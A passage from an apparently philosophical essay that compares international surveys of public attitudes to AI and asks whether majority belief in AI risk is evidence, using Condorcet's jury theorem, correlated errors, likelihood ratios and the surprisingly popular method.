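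Australians also stand out in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, which also says that people in emerging economies trust AI most. But people can expect benefits from AI without trusting it. Across all 47 countries, 83% expected a wide range of benefits and only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, as reported in The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

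### Is the world optimistic?

In Pew's 2025 survey, people excited about AI outnumbered those concerned about it in only two of 25 countries, South Korea and Israel. Yet in September 2026 Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). A change in opinion probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pew published its own 37-country survey the same month, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes growing concern in some places and pessimism about jobs and inequality.

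Pew and Gallup do agree about where people worry most. Pew found concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup found high levels of worry in Western ones (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). So the surveys are better evidence of how worry differs between countries than of whether people in general find AI threatening.

Even the rankings of countries change with the question. India is near the bottom of Pew's list for concern. But when GlobeScan surveyed Generation Z in 33 countries in 2025, 40% of young Indians called the dangers of AI "very serious", tying with young Americans for the highest share. Indonesia was just behind at 39%, and China was far lower (*Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, 2026). Indonesians were also the most likely to describe themselves as cautious in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across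 17 markets*, while people in Hong Kong were the most optimistic.

These results needn't conflict, because a person can think the dangers are very serious and still be more excited than concerned. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked about the two feelings separately. On average across 30 countries, 52% said products and services using AI excited them and 53% said AI made them nervous (Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). Since these add up to 105%, at least one person in 20 felt both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that the same people often have both feelings.

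### Extinction and control

The big international surveys rarely ask about extinction or about losing control of AI. In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). But someone who has never thought about people losing control of AI could rank it that high because they expect to lose their job to it.

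Pew's question about regulation is relevant to the tool intuition, which depends mainly on the assumption that people can control AI. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but the share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. This gap presumably reflects how people judge their governments more than how controllable they think software is. Trust in foreign powers also varies. In Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

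### Why do countries differ?

The effect of a country's income on attitudes to AI seems to depend on the question and the year. In 2021 people in poorer countries were the most likely to expect harm from AI. In 2026 Pew found more concern in high-income countries, where people were also more likely to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may have changed opinion, or people in poorer countries may expect AI to harm their country without feeling personally worried. The gap was small in Pew's 2025 data, where the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones.

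Economic growth may matter more than income. Ipsos says that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook, perhaps because people who have watched living standards rise expect the next technology to raise them further. Japan doesn't fit this pattern, since its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s but its people are much less worried about AI than Americans are.

Trust in government predicts concern about AI somewhat better. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between trusting one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned about AI is −0.51, so trust accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Without India, the most trusting country, the correlation is −0.42. Australia and Japan don't fit the pattern, since Australians have a lot of both trust and worry and the Japanese have relatively little of either. The pattern also holds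 within countries. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. But worry about AI could be lowering people's trust in regulators, rather than low trust causing the worry.

Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested another explanation for East Asia's optimism, which is that China, Japan and South Korea lead in developing AI. But the United States leads too, and its people are among the most worried.

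In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But countries where more people had heard a lot were slightly more concerned overall, with a correlation of 0.36. This doesn't show that learning about AI makes a person worry, because people in wealthier countries have heard more about AI (Pew gives a correlation of 0.81 with GDP per person), and those countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

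Using AI is also different from having heard of it, and may affect some worries differently from others. In YouGov's 2023 survey, Americans who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity than those who never used them.

### Astro Boy and the Terminator

People often attribute the contrast between East and West to culture. Americans grew up with the Terminator, while the Japanese grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot. Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, also recognises spirits in natural objects, so a machine with something like a mind may seem more natural there.

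None of these surveys tests this, because they don't compare people by the films they have seen or by what they believe about minds. The Japanese may not even be unusually fond of robots. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots*, a 2007 paper by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, reports a survey of 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they weren't typical of their countries. Shinto also can't explain why South Koreans are even less worried than the Japanese. Unfamiliarity with films like *The Terminator* can't explain it either, because many South Koreans have seen that film.

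Even if the story about Shinto were true, it wouldn't support the tool intuition. Someone who readily sees a mind in a machine already accepts that AI could be a being with intentions, which is what people with the tool intuition deny. Such a person would be calm about AI because they expected it to be friendly.

### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that comparable data are hard to collect across more than 140 countries because a question that is clear in one may confuse people in another. A Japanese translator could render "concerned" as *fuan*, which is closer to anxiety, or *kenen*, which is closer to misgivings, and people might agree more readily with one than the other.

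Some people had barely heard of AI before they were asked to judge it. In India, only 46% told Pew they had heard a lot or a little about AI, but 74% said how its growing use made them feel, so at least 28% gave a feeling about AI though they hadn't said they had heard of it. Interviewers had just described AI to them as designed to learn human tasks such as "recognizing speech or pictures". That description makes AI sound like a tool, whereas the World Risk Poll's thinking machines sound more like beings.

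How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Pew interviewed people by phone or face to face in most countries. Ipsos works mainly online, and in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia its samples are more urban and educated than the population. Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, so an online poll will probably exaggerate enthusiasm most in countries where many people are rarely online. This may be why Ipsos describes Latin Americans as relatively positive about AI, while Brazil is one of the most worried countries in Pew's survey.

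Countries also differ in response style, meaning how people tend to answer surveys regardless of the topic. In a 1995 study of rating scales, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in the United States and Canada. Similarly, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of the Japanese chose Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited", compared with 38% of Americans. But this habit alone doesn't seem to explain the differences between countries, because they remain among people who chose a side. Of those people, 83% were mainly concerned in the United States, 64% in Japan and 42% in South Korea.

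### Measurement invariance

A survey question has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries are worried about AI. In the first country, 90% of the worried people tell a pollster that they are mainly concerned. In the second, a third of them politely choose the middle option instead. The poll will show 54% concerned in the first country and 40% in the second, a 14-point gap, even though worry is equally common in both.

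The usual test for invariance checks whether answers to several questions about the same attitude are related in the same way in every country. Pew has only one question about excitement and the World Risk Poll has only one about harm, so researchers can't run this test on either.

Pollsters could also check whether people in different countries use a danger scale differently by asking them all to rate the same few AI systems, from a program that translates letters to one that runs a power grid without supervision. Gary King and colleagues used a similar method in a 2004 paper on comparing survey answers across cultures. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, and the Chinese respondents reported having more, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. The researchers had also asked everyone to rate how much say the same imaginary people had.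 When they used these ratings to adjust for how each group used the scale, the order reversed.

### Different intuitions or different circumstances?

These differences count against calling either intuition universal common sense. On Lycan's account, almost everyone should agree with a common-sense proposition once it is stated in general terms. But in 2019, nearly half of North Americans expected thinking machines to do mostly harm, compared with only 9% of people in China. Measurement could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

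Americans and Chinese people can answer surveys about AI differently without having different intuitions about its danger. A translator in Warsaw who is losing work to AI and a Kenyan farmer who gets useful advice from it could agree that beings smarter than humans would be dangerous, yet give Pew opposite answers because each is reasonably thinking of the AI in their own life.

Two other findings suggest that circumstances matter a lot. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap within one country is wider than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. Attitudes can also change faster than cultures usually do. In many of the 30 countries that Ipsos surveys, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI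 Index Report 2026* (2026).

To find out whether the intuitions themselves differ, pollsters would have to ask people in many countries about the same imagined system. For example, they could ask whether it would be dangerous to build a system that is smarter than any human, pursues its own goals and can't be switched off. If South Koreans and Americans gave the same answer, their disagreement about AI in daily life would come from different expectations about what AI will be like and who will control it. Other researchers couldn't reproduce most of the early findings of cultural differences over philosophers' imaginary cases, which is a weak reason to expect agreement here too.

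## Is majority belief in AI risk evidence that the risk is real?

Agreement is often good evidence, though even if people in every country agreed that advanced AI was dangerous, they could all be wrong. If you think the recycling lorry comes tomorrow but notice that all your neighbours have put their bins out this morning, you should probably put yours out too. Thomas Kelly points out in *Consensus Gentium* (2011) that we revise our beliefs like this all the time, and that it is usually reasonable.

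Polls have found majorities for some claims about AI risk and against others, depending on the wording. To see the most that majority belief could show, suppose a careful poll found that a clear majority thinks advanced AI seriously threatens human survival.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each has the same probability p of answering correctly, which is called competence. The votes are also independent, so that, given the truth, one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then:

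Σ C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), added up over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any single voter.

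| Voters | Competence | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.648 |
| 1,001 | 0.51 | about 0.74 |
| 1,001 | 0.49 | about 0.26 |

As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if competence is above one half and 0 if it is below. Large groups therefore magnify small differences in competence. Someone who thinks competence is equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.49 should give the majority a 50% chance of being right, so they would learn nothing from the poll about who is correct.

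### Are people better than a coin?

It seems reasonable to assume that people are right more often than wrong overall, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that this may not hold for every type of question. Jurors may usually judge guilt well, yet do worse than chance when lying witnesses seem honest. Nobody knows whether AI risk is a type of question that people usually get right, since there have been no earlier superintelligences to learn from.

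The poll could be informative even if most people knew nothing about the question. Suppose 90% of people answer at random and the other 10% are right 60% of the time. The average chance of being right is then 51%, and a majority of 1,001 such people would be correct about 74% of the time. This works because random answers tend to cancel out, but a mistake that pushes many people in the same direction does not.

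Competence can also depend on which answer is true. Someone who calls every new technology dangerous will be right about AI only if it is dangerous. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a panel asked whether the global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. The panel will find this claim easy to reject if it is false but hard to recognise as true if it is true. "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" is similarly specific, so most people might reject it even if it were true. "AI could be dangerous" is so easy to accept that most people might agree with it even if AI turned out to be harmless.

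There also has to be something for the voters to be right about. "I am concerned" describes a feeling, and people may not even have the same technology in mind, as Second Raven argues in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*

A pollster could ask for estimates instead of votes, but combining estimates only removes errors that go in different directions. At a cattle fair in 1906, the scientist Francis Galton found that the median guess of an ox's weight was within 0.8% of the truth. The public's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, however, changed so much with the answer format that at least one format must produce a large error that most people share, and combining estimates would not remove it.

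### A thousand people who saw the same films

People in a poll usually don't know how the others answered, but their answers may still not be independent. If two people have seen *The Terminator* and read the same headline about a laboratory leader's warning, anything misleading in the film or the headline may mislead them both. The same goes for two people who think AI is harmless because they have used the same spreadsheets.

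There is some evidence of such shared causes. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes people's inflated expectations of AI partly to news and entertainment, and mentions a survey in which a quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites an argument that experts strongly influence how the public sees AI's risks. If they do, someone who adds a public poll to an expert survey may be counting the same judgments twice.

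But people don't automatically follow prominent figures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that high-profile warnings of extinction had increased public interest in regulating AI. People can believe a warning without taking an interest in regulation, so the finding is only weak evidence that they think for themselves.

Even weak correlation between people's errors makes a large poll much less informative. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. A common approximation for that smaller number is:

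n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors.

| Correlation (ρ) | 1,001 people count as about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |

With a correlation of 0.1, even a poll of the whole world would give no more information than a poll of ten independent people, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. If each person had a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 independent people would almost certainly be right, but the majority of nine would be right about 73% of the time. These figures are rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a majority, and nobody has measured ρ for beliefs about AI risk.

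A lopsided result can be a sign that the assumptions are wrong. If 1,001 people each had an independent 51% chance of being right, about 51% would say yes if the risk were real and about 49% if it weren't, give or take a few points. A result like Quinnipiac's, in which 73% said they were concerned, would be practically impossible. So either people are much better or much worse judges than that, or something has pushed them in the same direction, and the size of the majority doesn't show which.

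The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared causes. They assume that people's judgments are independent once we take those causes into account, and that the causes help people at least as often as they mislead them. Suppose the films, headlines and expert statements people share have a 70% chance of being a good guide, in which case each person is right 60% of the time, and a 30% chance of being misleading, in which case each person is right 40% of the time. Overall, one person is then right 54% of the time. As more people vote, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 70% but never passes it. A larger poll helps us find out what people conclude from their shared information, but not whether that information is reliable.

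### Would people worry anyway?

It is more useful to ask how much likelier a poll result is if the risk is real than if it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. Loren Meierding applied the same kind of reasoning to whether widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists.

Suppose the probability that most people would be worried is 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.7 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The first row of the table shows how this would change the estimate of someone who had put the risk at 20%, and the other rows show stronger cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

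| Chance of a worried majority if the risk is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |

With the figures in the first row, finding that most people were *not* worried would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.3 would lower a 20% probability to 14%.

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth, but a ratio not far above 1 seems more plausible than a ratio of 8. Most people don't worry about every threat a pollster mentions (only a quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity), so a majority worried about AI is slightly stronger evidence. But if people were mainly responding to evidence about AI, we might expect a clearer trend in YouGov's surveys since 2023, unless the good and bad news balanced out.

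The exact size of a majority could be more informative than the fact that there is one. Suppose we knew that 80% of people would be worried if AI were dangerous, and 70% if it were harmless. If a large poll then found that 71% were worried, that would be good evidence that AI was harmless, even though a big majority was worried. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) makes the general point that the right answer would be easy to find if we knew how people would vote in each possible world, though we can poll them only in the actual one.

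### When an answer is more popular than expected

People may still have some idea of how others would answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The pollster then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

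Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate this with a question about whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. It is west, but most people say east because most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose 30% of people know the right answer, and on average they expect only 15% of others to know it. The other 70% expect 10% of people to say west. The average prediction for "west" is then:

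0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

Since 30% actually said west, that answer is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. The method works here because the people who know the right answer also know that most others don't.

The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on subjects such as state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices, according to MIT's *Better wisdom from crowds* (2017). Predicting the future is harder. Rutchick and colleagues compared the two methods on sports results and the 2018 US elections, and also looked at statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight.

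| Predictions | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

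Among knowledgeable people, the surprisingly popular method did slightly better than a majority vote, but in general samples it made little difference or did worse. It also did worse among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, getting 71.8% of the elections right, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote of the same people.

Researchers have adapted the method to forecasts about AI. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes a contest about AI progress up to 2030. In one example, 59 forecasters estimated a quantity of computing and predicted what the others would estimate. The organisers could later check how well the method worked.

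A pollster could do something similar for AI risk by asking people whether AI threatens human survival and what share of others will say it does. If 45% said yes, the surprisingly popular answer would be yes when the average prediction was 30% and no when it was 60%.

This would be worth trying, but the result would be hard to trust. Prelec says the method finds the right answer when the crowd collectively has enough information to determine it, and it isn't clear that anyone has that information about superintelligence. People on both sides also think they have noticed something most others have missed. Someone who has studied AI safety may expect to be in the minority because few people know the arguments, and a programmer who thinks AI is harmless may expect the same because films have misled most people.

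People can also misjudge what others think for reasons unrelated to special knowledge. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others believe in human-caused climate change. This makes the correct answer the surprisingly popular one. But a mistaken belief could also be surprisingly popular if people didn't talk about it much.

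### Why do most people believe it?

Kelly's essay is about an old argument that the widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists. He thinks we should treat such arguments as inferences to the best explanation, so a widespread belief supports a claim only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why so many people believe it.

Suppose ten people work on a hard sum and nine get 138. You should believe them even if you are the tenth and the best mathematician in the group, because you are more likely to have made a mistake than nine people are to have all made the same one. But if one person did the sum and the other eight copied, their agreement is no more evidence than that one person's answer.

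John Stuart Mill thought that for a "thinker", other people's opinions are only second-hand evidence and a reason to examine the grounds for them. Kelly replies that thinkers make mistakes too, so even someone who has seen all the evidence can learn from how others responded to it. By that reasoning, a person who has read every argument about AI risk should still give some weight to what other careful readers concluded, though most people in a poll haven't read the arguments.

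Less informed people can also be worth listening to if they have seen evidence you haven't. In another of Kelly's examples, you watch someone draw ten marbles from an urn, replacing each one, and then you estimate the share that are black. Someone else watches the next six draws and gives a lower estimate. You should lower yours a little, even though you have seen more draws. If enough people have each watched a few different draws, their combined opinion should outweigh yours.

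People have firsthand experience of some things relevant to AI. Most parents have seen for themselves that a much better planner usually beats a weaker one, so wide agreement about that is good evidence. Most computer users have seen that ordinary programs do nothing until someone runs them. But nobody has watched a superintelligence choose its goals or tested whether people could control one. A thousand people can add interpretations of what they have heard about those questions, but no new observations.

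Defenders of the argument about God can reply that peoples who had little contact with each other came to believe in gods, and that many believers keep their faith after years of reflection. Both replies are weaker for AI risk. News and films about AI reach most of the world, and people in East Asia were far less likely than North Americans to expect thinking machines to do harm. Many people have also thought little about the question, so their unchanged belief is little evidence that the risk is real.

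Kelly adds that a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even before anyone has shown that the explanation is true. If films could explain why most people fear AI, their fear is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than it would otherwise be. Evidence against the rival explanation should then restore some of that support, and the experiment with human-sounding descriptions of AI restores a little.

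### Could a better kind of majority help?

Goodin and Spiekermann (2018) defend majorities more generally in *An epistemic theory of democracy*, arguing that democracies tend to find the truth. They reinterpret competence and independence so that jury theorems can apply to real politics. LSE's *Book Review* (2020) lists their conditions as competence, independence and sincerity. Goodin and Spiekermann don't think these always hold, and they end the book by using the Trump and Brexit campaigns to show how things can go wrong.

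Some people may answer polls about AI insincerely. Someone who is angry with technology companies may say they fear extinction because it is the most critical answer available. They lose nothing by answering this way, and one answer won't change the result.

Competence might be easier to improve. When people discuss a question, they share information, which makes their judgments more alike but usually better. Discussion can also spread mistakes, for instance if a confident speaker wins everyone over. To get the benefits without relying on a single discussion, researchers could hold 20 citizens' panels that had no contact with each other. Each would spend several days hearing from a different set of experts on both sides, then vote in secret. If 17 of the 20 panels reached the same conclusion, that would be better evidence than 73% agreement in a telephone poll. The panelists would still share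 a culture, so their agreement would be far from proof.

### Being right and having the right to decide

A majority can be entitled to make a decision even if its opinion is poor evidence. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows the odds much better. The refusal is almost no evidence about the odds, but the surgeon still has to respect it, because the patient will have to live with the result.

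The philosopher David Estlund makes a related argument about democracy. He accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone excluded could therefore reasonably object. With AI, the obvious candidates for better judges are AI researchers, but they disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

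Decisions about AI also depend on how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits. Two people could agree that a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing cancer, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Expertise in machine learning wouldn't settle their disagreement. So someone who thinks the public's fears are baseless can consistently accept a law that limits AI because most people want it. If most people were happy for companies to build superintelligence, their approval would weaken the democratic case for a ban without making superintelligence any safer.

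A poll does not have the authority of an election. People who answer a pollster haven't had to choose between policies or take responsibility for the choice. Governments have good reason to pay attention when 86% of Americans say they want independent safety standards, but it is still up to elected representatives to decide what the standards should be.

Even an election has limited authority here. A majority may be entitled to decide what risks it will bear, but extinction would also kill those who voted against taking the risk and everyone in countries that had no vote. A majority of Americans probably has no right to accept that risk on behalf of Kenyans. A ban could also harm Kenyans by delaying medicines that some of them need. The harm would be permanent for those who died waiting, but the survivors could still vote to lift the ban.
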